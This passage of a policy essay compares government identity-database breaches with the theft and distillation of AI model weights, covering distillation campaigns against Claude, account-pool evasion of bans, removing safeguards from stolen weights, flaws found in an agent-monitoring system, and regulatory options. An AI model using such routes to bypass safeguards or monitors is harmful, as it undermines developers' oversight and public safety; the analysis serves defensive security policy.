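The newspaper and the authority could both have been right about the facts. Perhaps nobody copied the database, and the search tool worked as designed. But a resident is no better off because the stranger who bought their address used a valid login. The newspaper's purchase shows that outsiders could buy access, but not how many did or how many people they looked up.

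### A ministry's account in Argentina

In October 2021 someone posted photographs and personal details of 44 well-known Argentines on Twitter, including the president and the footballer Lionel Messi. The data came from the national registry of persons, RENAPER. The poster also offered to sell information on anyone else in the country.

The interior ministry, which is responsible for the registry, said nobody had broken into the database. It said someone had used a health ministry account to look up 19 of the photographs at about the time they appeared online. The poster claimed to have a copy of the whole registry, but the government denied this. The known lookups prove that someone misused the account, but not that anyone copied the registry.

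Nineteen records are a few dozen kilobytes of text plus some photographs, far too little to trigger an egress limit. They are still enough for many of a spy's purposes, such as checking one traveller's identity or finding one dissident's address.

A limit on queries works better against someone who wants the whole register. An account that looks up one person every five seconds, day and night, would need about eight years to look up 50 million people. But a thousand accounts would need about three days, and a register that serves thousands of offices has that many accounts to steal or rent. So the operator has to look for patterns across accounts as well as within each one.

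Returning less information per query also helps. A bank often needs to know only whether a customer's details match the register, and Aadhaar's basic check answers yes or no. An operator could restrict full records to officials with an open case on the person, and add a few invented people as decoys. A corrupt clerk can still look up a neighbour who has a genuine case.

### Distillation as a permitted query

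Distillation resembles the Indian and Argentine cases because the customer uses the service much as its designers intended. Each answer is genuine, so the output check described above would pass it. An egress limit would not help either. If 151 million answers averaged 4 kilobytes each, they would total about 600 gigabytes. A large provider may send a terabyte of text each day, so over three months these answers would be less than 1 per cent of the text it sends.

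In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September the company had accused seven Chinese developers. It published these totals for five of them:

| Developer | Exchanges, more than | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
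|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which campaign was most intense. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The other two developers obtained exchanges less directly. SenseTime bought some from companies that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to American models, probably to collect the exchanges.

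According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude instead of answering them with their own models, and saved the answers for training. These customers were unknowingly sending their data to a second company in another country. Some of the requests contained secrets, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but US agencies have made similar ones. In their September 2026 warning, NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They also named StepFun, which is not among the seven companies on Anthropic's list, but did not name Xiaomi or SenseTime. Puzzlingly, they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, although both came out after R1's release in early 2025.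 They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The agencies also do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation.

The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share intelligence with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make the stolen data less useful, but the companies would risk giving worse answers to customers they wrongly suspected.

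Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, and can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. It also shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full record, because the full record is especially useful for training a copy.

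Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in "reasoning tokens", so the figure covers the model's reasoning but not necessarily its final answers. Anthropic also cannot count distillers it has not detected. A 99 per cent cut in a campaign of Alibaba's size would still leave 1.5 million exchanges.

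### What only the weights give

A distilled model imitates the original in the areas the exchanges covered, and often somewhat beyond them. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges hardly mention either subject, because general reasoning ability carries over. The distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals, according to Brown and colleagues' summary of earlier research.

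The distiller also needs a model to train, the computing power to train it, and engineers who know how. Someone who steals the weights immediately gets all of the original model's abilities, including those no customer has thought to ask about.

Stealing weights can also give a thief a model that the developer has chosen not to offer. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Its contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview that spring shows that access restrictions can fail. But a company can keep its best model off the internet, and a state that wanted that model would then have to steal the weights or enough research to build its own.

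Safeguards can also make a public model less useful to distillers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because of the safeguards. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. This suggests that safeguards work, but that what distillers can get may depend on the least careful developer. With Fable's weights, Zhipu could have tried to remove the safeguards itself.

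## What can be repaired after a theft

Once a thief has a copy of the data, the owner can attempt four kinds of repair:

- revoking the stolen item, as a bank does when it cancels a card
- limiting its use, so that the thief gains less from having it
- compensating the people whom the theft harmed
- closing the route, so that nobody can get in the same way again

Governments have often compensated victims and closed the route the thief used, since both mostly require money and work on their own systems. They could rarely invalidate the stolen data. The UK Electoral Commission, for example, now requires multi-factor login, but it cannot replace the names and addresses of 40 million voters.

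### Credit monitoring for OPM's victims

OPM paid for identity-theft services, including credit monitoring, searches of black-market websites, help restoring stolen identities, and insurance. Coverage initially lasted 18 months for the theft of personnel records and three years for the theft of background files. Congress then required ten years of coverage, with $5 million of insurance per person. Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026) puts OPM's two contracts with the provider ID Experts at $340 million and up to $416 million.

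Credit monitoring alerts people after someone has opened an account in their name, so it does not prevent the fraud. A credit freeze can prevent it, at little or no cost, by stopping lenders from seeing a person's credit report. GAO's *Identity Theft Services* (2017) found no study of whether offering services such as credit monitoring after a breach reduces harm. About 25 per cent of eligible people enrolled after the personnel theft, and 12 per cent after the theft of background files. One provider with a government contract covering more than 4 million people had paid a single insurance claim by April 2016, for $1,519.

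Victims also sued, and a 2022 settlement made $63 million available to those who could show that the breach had caused them financial hardship. The government paid $4.8 million to just over 5,000 people, and the rest went back to the Treasury. The low claims add only weak evidence that the theft was espionage, because identity-theft insurance covers few losses and people can seldom trace a fraud to one breach.

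None of these measures addressed the harm to intelligence work. Credit monitoring cannot show whether a foreign intelligence service has read an official's vetting file, and GAO listed state espionage among the threats against which identity theft services have limited value.

The CIA tried to limit the use of the stolen data by withdrawing officers from Beijing. HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records* describes the withdrawal as a precaution, and CNN (2015) reported that US officials thought National Security Agency and Defense Intelligence Agency staff in China were also at risk of exposure. Moving an officer home reduces the immediate danger, but the agency loses that officer's work in Beijing. The thieves also still have the records and may recognise the officer in another country.

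Fingerprints are harder still to repair. "One of the features of a good credential is it is revocable," a security expert said in AIwire's *OPM Breach Impacts 5.6M, Not 1.1M, Fingerprints* (2015). A government can stop accepting a fingerprint as sufficient proof of identity, but another state can still use the print to expose a spy. OPM said in September 2015 that experts thought the scope for misuse was limited but could change as technology evolved. It promised that a group including the FBI and the intelligence agencies would look for ways to prevent misuse.

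### South Korea's resident numbers

Every South Korean has a resident registration number that begins with their date of birth and a digit for their sex. By 2014, experts estimated that thieves had stolen the numbers and personal details of about 80 per cent of the country's 50 million people, according to *South Korea* (2014), an Associated Press story in the Macau Daily Times. The big thefts listed in the story were from companies. In July 2011, for instance, a breach at the internet company SK Communications exposed the details of 35 million people, according to *De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data*.

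People had to give their number to banks, employers and shops, which then treated knowing the number as evidence of identity. Six men arrested for trading the details of some 27 million people told police that they paid 1 won, less than a tenth of a US cent, for each name and matching number.

The South Korean government considered issuing a new number to everyone over 17. An official estimated that this would cost the state at least 700 billion won (about $650 million), and companies might have had to spend several trillion won more. Oh Byeong-il, a digital-rights activist, objected that thieves would steal the new numbers too if organisations went on using them everywhere. He wanted different numbers for different purposes. By his argument, replacing the numbers would be wasted effort unless the government also limited how widely each one was used.

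South Korea instead let individuals apply for a new number. District offices had refused to give new numbers to five victims of the SK Communications breach, and the interior ministry argued that changing numbers would cause confusion and unnecessary spending. In December 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled the ban on changes unconstitutional (Lee, 2015, *Resident registration number change should be allowed*).

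The new rules took effect on 30 May 2017. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of the *Resident Registration Act* (2016), people can apply for a new number if a leak of their current one has harmed their safety, health or property, or is likely to. A committee normally has six months to decide, and it can refuse applicants who are trying to hide a criminal record or evade a legal duty.

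Few people have used this right. The Asia Business Daily's *Identity Theft Leads to Changing Even ○○○○○○* reports 9,318 requests between June 2017 and August 2024, about one for every 4,300 victims in the 2014 estimate. Three-quarters of the applicants cited financial damage, so many probably applied after a fraud rather than to prevent one.

A new number also protects its holder only where organisations have stopped accepting the old one. In August 2026, people still had to visit each of their financial institutions to update their number, according to The Korea Times' *Name, resident number changes to automatically apply at all financial institutions* (2026). The government planned to have the institutions share changes automatically.

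### Estonia's certificates

Estonia built its identity card so that the state could revoke part of it. The card's chip holds a private key, a secret number that the holder uses to log in to services and sign documents. A certificate links the holder's name to a matching public key, which anyone may see. When an online service receives a signature, it checks it against the public key and confirms that the certificate is still valid. The state can therefore make a key useless everywhere by changing the status of its certificate, while the holder keeps the same name and card.

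On 30 August 2017, researchers warned the Estonian Information System Authority of a flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon. The flaw could eventually have let an attacker calculate a card's private key from its public key and then impersonate the cardholder. It affected 800,000 Estonian cards and at least a billion chips worldwide, according to the authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

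The Estonian Information System Authority acknowledged in *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* that Estonia began updating the cards on 31 October and immediately ran into technical problems. On 3 November, after the researchers had published their work, the police and border guard suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. The Estonian government (2017) said that the cards would still work as physical identification and holders could renew their certificates online or at a police service point.

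By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95 per cent of those in electronic use. The state then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others, most of which had not been used electronically for a year. The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reported no known case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

The repair depended on features Estonia had built in before anyone knew about the flaw. It could suspend certificates without cancelling them, and people could update their cards from home with a card reader. The chips also contained several cryptographic libraries, and the Authority thought the crisis would have been much worse without them.

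Estonia's task was still easier than OPM's. As far as anyone knows, no thief had the keys, and the researchers' warning came 65 days before the suspension. Revocation protects only future use. Someone who had already copied a document encrypted for one of the flawed keys could still try to calculate the key and read the document.

### The leak of LLaMA

Nobody has to check a certificate before running an AI model. A weights file is a list of numbers with no connection to the developer, who cannot recall it or switch it off remotely. A developer could train a model to work well only when a request contains a secret phrase, but a thief might be able to undo this with further training. The closest equivalent to Estonia's design is hardware that uses the weights without releasing them, which a developer would need to install before the theft.

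In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within days, the full model appeared on BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central copy to delete. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a member of the internet forum 4chan had shared the model.

Meta tried to contain the LLaMA leak through copyright law. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent on 20 March, a company acting for Meta asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a project that allegedly hosted the model or helped people download it. GitHub applied the request to the project and all its copies, 403 in total. This made the model somewhat harder to find but did not affect anyone who had already downloaded it. In a letter to Meta that June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee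 on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors".

LLaMA is an imperfect precedent for a state's theft of weights. Meta had sent the file to outside researchers, and whoever leaked it wanted other people to have it. Meta could at least find public copies and send takedown notices to the sites hosting them. A state would probably keep a stolen model on its own machines, where the developer could neither find it nor ask anyone to remove it.

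### What remains after a theft of weights

After its weights are stolen, a developer can still close the route the thief used and, with help from others, limit what the thief does with them. Most of these measures depend on other organisations.

| Measure | Who has to act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal action | Developer, prosecutors, courts | Cannot reach a state's own machines |
| Denying hardware | Governments, chip makers, cloud companies | The thief may already have enough chips |
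| Changing credentials | Developer, cloud partners | Protects only what the thief has not yet taken |
| Warning governments | Developer, security agencies | Useful only if agencies can act on the warning |
| Speeding up defences | Software makers, infrastructure operators, health agencies | Some defences take years |

Legal action works best against a thief who needs to do business openly. A company that sold access to a stolen model would need customers, a bank and a hosting provider, and a court could pressure all three. Lawyers dispute whether copyright covers weights, but trade-secret law offers another basis for a case, as it did against Linwei Ding. An intelligence service that used the model only internally would have much less to fear from a court.

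Denying the thief hardware limits how much they can use the model, but is unlikely to stop them from using it at all. A one-terabyte model would fit on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, which together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory. A thief might need only a handful of these servers to run a few copies that search for software flaws, but would need far more to serve millions of customers or run huge teams of AI agents. Export controls are therefore more effective against large-scale use than against a small, dangerous project. They also work slowly, because a government cannot recall chips that the thief already owns.

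Changing credentials revokes the intruder's access, but the intruder still has the stolen model. The developer and its cloud partners would first have to search for other intruders, to avoid repeating OPM's failed eviction, and then replace every password and key that the intruder might have seen. This would protect the next model and any research the thief had not yet copied.

The developer can also test what the stolen model can do, which is an advantage over a government that has lost a register. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run it on widely used programs and report the flaws to the programs' makers before the thief exploits them. If the model gives real help with biological weapons, health agencies could prepare and companies that sell synthetic DNA could check orders more strictly.

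This head start helps only if the developer reports the theft quickly and defenders act on the report. A developer that kept a theft of weights as quiet as OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion would leave everyone else unprepared. Fixes also take time to spread, as the LastPass break-in showed.

Compensation would be difficult to organise. OPM could write to the people in its files, but a developer whose model weights were stolen could not tell from them who would later be harmed. A hospital that suffered a cyberattack might never learn that the attacker had used a stolen model, and so would have no reason to seek compensation from the model's developer.

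### How quickly the stolen asset ages

Addresses and debts in an identity record go out of date, but fingerprints, birth dates and past drug use stay useful for as long as the person lives. A junior official's vetting file may gain value as the official is promoted. One provider of identity theft services told GAO that a state can wait much longer than other thieves before using stolen data, which might justify longer coverage for victims.

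OPM's ten years of credit monitoring for breach victims were due to end in 2026. The agency considered an extension but decided against it because the cost was too high and the claims too few. In August, Senator Mark Warner and Delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton introduced a bill to provide lifetime coverage, according to CyberScoop. Warner said that "the threat remains", as Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported. He is right, but OPM also has a point, because credit monitoring does little about the espionage that makes the threat last so long.

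A stolen model loses its lead much faster. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. On these figures, a thief who took a leading model on its release day would be ahead of downloadable models for roughly three to seven months. If copying it over a slow connection took 93 days, much of that lead would be gone before the thief could run it.

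The advantage from a theft could last longer than the estimates suggest. They compare public models, and a thief might take an unreleased one. Benchmarks can also miss differences that matter in practice. If Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distillation, better defences against it could widen the gap. A thief could also use the stolen model to help build its successor, and would then keep some of the benefit after the original was out of date.

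A more serious objection is that a model's dangerous abilities do not disappear when other models catch up. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon will still be able to do so in five years, even if every other model is better by then. If free models have gained the same ability, the thief no longer has an advantage, but more people can get help making such a weapon.

How long a stolen model remains dangerous depends on the defences against it. Software makers can fix the flaws that the model finds, although it can then search their newer programs too. Protection against a new disease may require vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation, which take much longer to provide. Ageing is therefore a good reason to worry less about the commercial loss from an old theft, but not about a model that can help cause mass deaths. Delaying the theft of such a model by even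 a few months could be valuable if governments used the time to prepare.

### Encrypted files that a thief can read later

A thief who takes an encrypted file can keep it in case they later steal the key, learn of a flaw in the encryption or get access to a computer powerful enough to break it. In *Quantum-Readiness* (2023), the US agencies CISA, NSA and NIST warned that attackers could already be collecting data to decrypt later. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic, but the ciphers that protect stored files are much less vulnerable. A file recorded as it crossed a network may therefore become readable sooner than one stolen from a backup.

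AI may shorten the time before a thief can decrypt stolen records. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. That is only partly reassuring for people whose encrypted records have already been stolen, because those records may still be sensitive in twenty years.

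The owner cannot strengthen the encryption on a thief's copy, so better encryption has to be in place before the theft. Governments have more reason to hurry with this than AI developers do. A vetting file that a foreign service first decrypts in 2040 could still expose an officer who joined in 2014. A model from 2026 would have little commercial value by then, though any help it could give with weapons might still be dangerous.

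## Warnings, audits and the power to compel repairs

OPM's leaders knew about many of its security weaknesses years before the breach. The House Oversight Committee found that they had failed to heed repeated recommendations from the agency's inspector general, a watchdog who works inside an agency but also reports to Congress. The committee's staff found warnings dating back to at least 2005. AI developers also know of weaknesses in their own security, and outsiders have less access to these companies than the inspector general had to OPM.

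### Ten years of warnings

In 2007 the inspector general's auditors classed OPM's poor security policies as a "material weakness", their most serious category, and they kept reporting serious problems in later years. In November 2014 they changed the rating of OPM's security management to the less serious "significant deficiency" because the agency had planned improvements, but the second intruder, X2, had copied the background files by then.

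The same audit found 11 OPM systems running without a valid authorisation, including two that hosted about two-thirds of the systems OPM operated itself. To authorise a federal system, a senior official must review tests of its security and accept the remaining risk in writing, both before it goes into use and periodically afterwards. Without this approval, a system's managers have less reason to believe it is safe, although it may still be secure.

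The auditors recommended that OPM consider shutting the 11 systems down. Archuleta kept them running, and told Congress in June 2015 that she had to consider everything the agency used them for. OPM's duties include administering federal pensions, so a shutdown could have caused immediate harm, whereas a breach seemed only possible. In April 2015, the month OPM discovered X2, the agency's chief information officer extended the expired authorisations without waiting for new tests.

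Repairs were also slow after the breach. GAO made 80 recommendations on OPM's security in reports published from 2015 to 2017. By September 2018, OPM had still not carried out 29 of them.

### Why known faults stayed open

The inspector general could inspect, report and recommend, but only OPM's managers could order a repair or switch a system off. Publishing the findings put some pressure on the managers, but it did not set a deadline or penalize them for missing one.

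Replacing old systems was also expensive. In 2015 OPM estimated that its new computer infrastructure would cost $93 million. The inspector general objected that this left out the cost of moving existing applications onto it, which could be the hardest part of the project. But OPM introduced two-factor login for remote users in early 2015, while the old systems were still running, so their age does not explain the long delay.

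OPM spent little on cybersecurity, and most of the risk fell on federal employees, their families and the intelligence agencies, who had no control over its budget. A director who moved money from pension processing to security would have faced complaints about late payments, and nobody would have noticed if the change prevented a breach.

Since December 2014, a US law has allowed the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding security directives to civilian agencies. In January 2024 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered them to disconnect a vulnerable Ivanti remote-access product within about two days. Such an order works well for a single, well-defined fault, but it would do less for an agency that needed to rebuild most of its network, as OPM did.

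### Penalties elsewhere

Authorities have responded to large breaches in very different ways.

| Organisation | Consequence | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency | Fine of 5.1 million leva (about €2.6 million) | Taxpayers |
| Philippine Commission on Elections | Privacy regulator recommended prosecuting the chairman | The chairman |
| UK tax authority (HMRC) | Chairman resigned | The chairman |
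| UK Electoral Commission | Reprimand, no fine | Nobody, financially |
| Equifax (private company) | Settlement of up to $700 million | The company and its shareholders |

The Bulgarian fine came to less than half a euro for each of the roughly six million people affected, and any money the agency paid would have come from taxpayers, including the victims. For this reason, the UK's data-protection regulator generally prefers to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them. Equifax's settlement came to less than $5 for each of the 147 million people in its breach, but the company had to pay it with its own money.

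Personal penalties avoid fining taxpayers, but they can punish the wrong person. A new director may inherit systems that were neglected for twenty years. The threat of dismissal also gives managers a reason to conceal a breach.

A fine would probably influence an AI developer more than a government agency, because the developer's owners would bear the cost. But regulators would struggle to set the amount, since nobody could list the victims, and the fine would come after an irreversible theft. For model weights, the power to compel repairs before a theft is therefore more useful than the power to punish.

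### The December 2026 ratings and Anthropic's reply

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to protect against criminal groups and insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Faisal reports. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the companies' statements about AI risks and their spending on security.

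EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies, not individual models. A company may guard an unreleased model more closely than one it serves to millions of customers, and a single rating would not show this difference.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating. An outsider cannot easily tell how low a transfer limit is, whether staff approve requests carelessly, or where old copies of the weights are. Without such access, RAND could have overlooked faults as easily as good controls. OPM's auditors had access and found problems that an outsider would probably have missed, such as the lack of an accurate server inventory.

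The objection also has an obvious remedy, which is for Anthropic to let independent assessors in. The objection matters most to whether the company fully meets SL3 and can therefore stop criminals and ordinary insiders. It matters much less to whether the company can stop states, because Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that it cannot promise to do so.

### What Anthropic's August report concedes

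In that report, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days. It said its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard, according to Faisal. It also said it was investing heavily to meet that standard.

Anthropic had previously given a different reason for excluding states. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded operations that specifically targeted the company because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. By August 2026, Anthropic was conceding that its protection was inadequate, which is a more worrying reason for the same exclusion.

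Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. rud.is lists three trends from the report:

- The company keeps adding computing power from different providers, some of which have weaker security than others.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps well-motivated attackers.
- Better customer checks and protections against distillation make it more expensive to misuse a model through the ordinary service, so stealing the weights becomes comparatively attractive.

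Given the last trend, a developer that blocks distillation should expect more attempts to steal its weights, and should strengthen its defences against both together.

The report is unusually frank, but outsiders can check little of it. According to rud.is, Anthropic attached caveats to six of its ten listed controls, but redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six controls. Publishing the details could help an attacker, but without them readers can't tell whether the caveats are minor or would change the company's rating.

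Anthropic's assessments of itself can also be wrong. The Next Web reported that in August the company downgraded one of its February verdicts, after discovering that the bioweapon filters had been off for its vendors' contractors. The February report was probably honest, since Anthropic did not yet know about the fault, but an outside tester might have looked elsewhere. Someone from the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed only some of them, according to rud.is.

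### How the commitments changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company can rewrite it. Between May 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic greatly changed its promises about strengthening security.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against states | Required once models could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry, at roughly SL4 |
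| If security falls behind | Pause training of models that need ASL-3 security until it is in place | No general promise to pause |
| Insiders with access to weights | Excluded from ASL-3 | Industry should be able to stop even the most privileged |
| Plans for better security | Named standards for future models | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security and did not have it, the company could first try temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would delete the weights. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements, while pressing the US government to regulate, if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections.

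Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also plans "moonshot" research into unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. It will delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. It will also delay if it knows that all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, until it can match those measures. These conditions are hard to verify because companies keep most details of their security secret.

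Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, assess the change for GovAI, a research organisation. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies, will weaken their own commitments in response. But the two authors came to view the update more favourably, because they thought it better to admit the constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour.

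They also relay the argument that removing the penalty may lead companies to assess risk more honestly. If crossing a threshold triggers an expensive upgrade or a pause, a company has a reason to decide that its model has not crossed it. OPM's managers had a similar incentive, since admitting that a system was unsafe would have meant repairing it or turning it off. However, the argument applies only where the company judges itself. If an independent assessor with no stake in the outcome decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, the requirement to upgrade or pause could remain.

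Anthropic's new policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. A risk report must go to an external reviewer if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of the company's board, can also ask for a review. Like the inspector general at OPM, the reviewer can publish disagreements but cannot order repairs.

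### Four ways to make developers comply

Several industries already face security rules enforced by an outside body. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American examples from sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that an effective system needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and a way to enforce it. OPM had requirements and regular checks, but enforcement was weak.

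The RAND researchers then outlined four options for AI. The table's ratings are their judgements, not measurements, because none of the options has yet operated for frontier AI.

| Option | Who runs it | Strongest sanction | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | New institute in the Department of Commerce | Suspending operations | High | High |
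| Authorisation for federal use | Federal purchasing authorities | Losing authorisation to supply the government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Consortium of companies and others | Losing certification | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | None | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues expect only one of their options, government-enforced standards, to defend against states. Congress would have to pass a law covering every developer of high-risk models. The institute would inspect sites, run its own penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and protect whistleblowers. It could demand corrections, impose growing penalties and publicly name companies that failed to comply. The law would also address Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, at least among American companies, because its domestic competitors would have to bear the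 same costs.

Federal authorisation would be quicker to set up, because the government could do it through its purchasing rules, but a company that did not want government business could ignore it. Authorisation also resembles the system that failed at OPM, where officials kept using unauthorised systems because they needed them. An agency that depended on an AI model might be equally reluctant to withdraw approval.

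An industry consortium would understand the technology well, and its members might take the rules more seriously if they had written them. But it would have to keep the rules mild enough for companies to join. A certificate showing that a company is protected against criminals could be useful, provided that nobody took it as proof of protection against states.

Even a regulator with legal power might hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals, banks and government departments use every day. The OPM case suggests applying the strongest sanctions before anyone depends on the system. A regulator could refuse permission to train a more capable model, or to copy its weights to a new data centre, until the developer fixes a known fault. Existing customers would keep their service, and the developer would have a strong reason to finish the repair.

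Mehta notes that the measures Rosen called for could still slow model development. The developer would bear that delay, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. The same mismatch kept OPM's faults unfixed, and it is a good reason to doubt that companies will choose enough security on their own. Neuberger thought they should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

### What mandatory testing would need

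Outside testing could settle disputes like the one over the December ratings, but only if testers have access to the developer's own network and its cloud partners' sites, including the old clusters and vendor platforms that companies tend to forget. The developer should not choose which systems the testers see.

Tests also need to carry consequences for faults that go unrepaired. OPM received accurate audits for years, but finding faults was not enough to get them repaired. A regulator could set a deadline for each serious fault, send the testers back to check the repair, and restrict new training if the fault remained. The developer could appeal, but someone outside the company would decide whether to accept the delay.

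Testers would also create some risk, because their reports would describe exactly how to break into a frontier company, and a state might steal the reports instead of looking for the faults itself. OPM's intruders took manuals for the same purpose. A regulator should therefore hold as few detailed findings as possible, keep them off ordinary office networks, and delete them after the developer has fixed the faults.

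### Government help and government custody

A government can help a developer protect its model weights without taking control of them. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing intelligence about attackers, setting standards jointly, and giving companies more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. According to Mehta, Rosen also wanted companies to receive classified threat assessments. A company can spend its security budget far better if it knows which suppliers a foreign service is trying to compromise.

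Custody would go further, with the government keeping the weights on its own secure sites and deciding who could use them. Supporters can cite RAND's view that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Governments have armed guards, classified networks and counterintelligence agencies, and they can spend money on security without losing customers to a rival.

The OPM breach is little evidence of how well the National Security Agency, for example, would protect model weights. OPM was a civilian personnel agency with poor basic security, and nobody proposes to give it the weights of frontier models. This weakens the objection that governments offering this protection lost their own databases. The US government may seem a poor guardian for model weights because it failed to protect the vetting files of its own officials, but those files were held by OPM.

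Supporters of custody reply that governments run classified systems differently, with separate networks, vetted staff and strictly controlled buildings. That is true, and these measures would block many of the routes intruders used in the identity-database breaches. For example, a stolen contractor password is of little use on a network with no internet connection.

But classified systems have failed too, mostly through insiders. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took many secret documents from the National Security Agency. In 2016 a CIA software developer, Joshua Schulte, stole the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing the following year. The CIA's own review estimated that he might have taken as much as 34 terabytes, many times the size of a trillion-weight model. It found that staff in the unit shared administrators' passwords, that the network had no effective controls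 on removable storage, and that the unit had prioritized building tools over securing them. The review also concluded that the agency might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead of publishing them.

The CIA case is closer to the theft of model weights than the OPM breach is. A small group of skilled engineers was building something valuable on an isolated network, under pressure to work quickly, and one of them stole it. The case shows that secrecy rules and vetted staff are no substitute for two-person approval, good logs and control of portable drives. It does not show that custody would fail, because the public rarely hears about classified systems that stay secure.

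Custody would also leave open who could compel repairs. The CIA has an inspector general too, but its managers can still put off expensive changes. The public would know even less about the CIA's faults than it does about Anthropic's. The dispute over DOGE's access to Social Security data suggests that political leaders could also order the custodian to give them or their allies access to the most capable models. A law could require a court or a separate agency to approve each new kind of use, but it would have to hold up against a government that wanted an exception.

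Moving a commercial model to a government site would not isolate it, because it would still have to serve customers. Government custody makes most sense for a model that a company has not released and uses mainly for research, or for one too dangerous to sell. Even then, the government would have to admit the company's researchers, and some of them are foreign citizens who might not get a security clearance.

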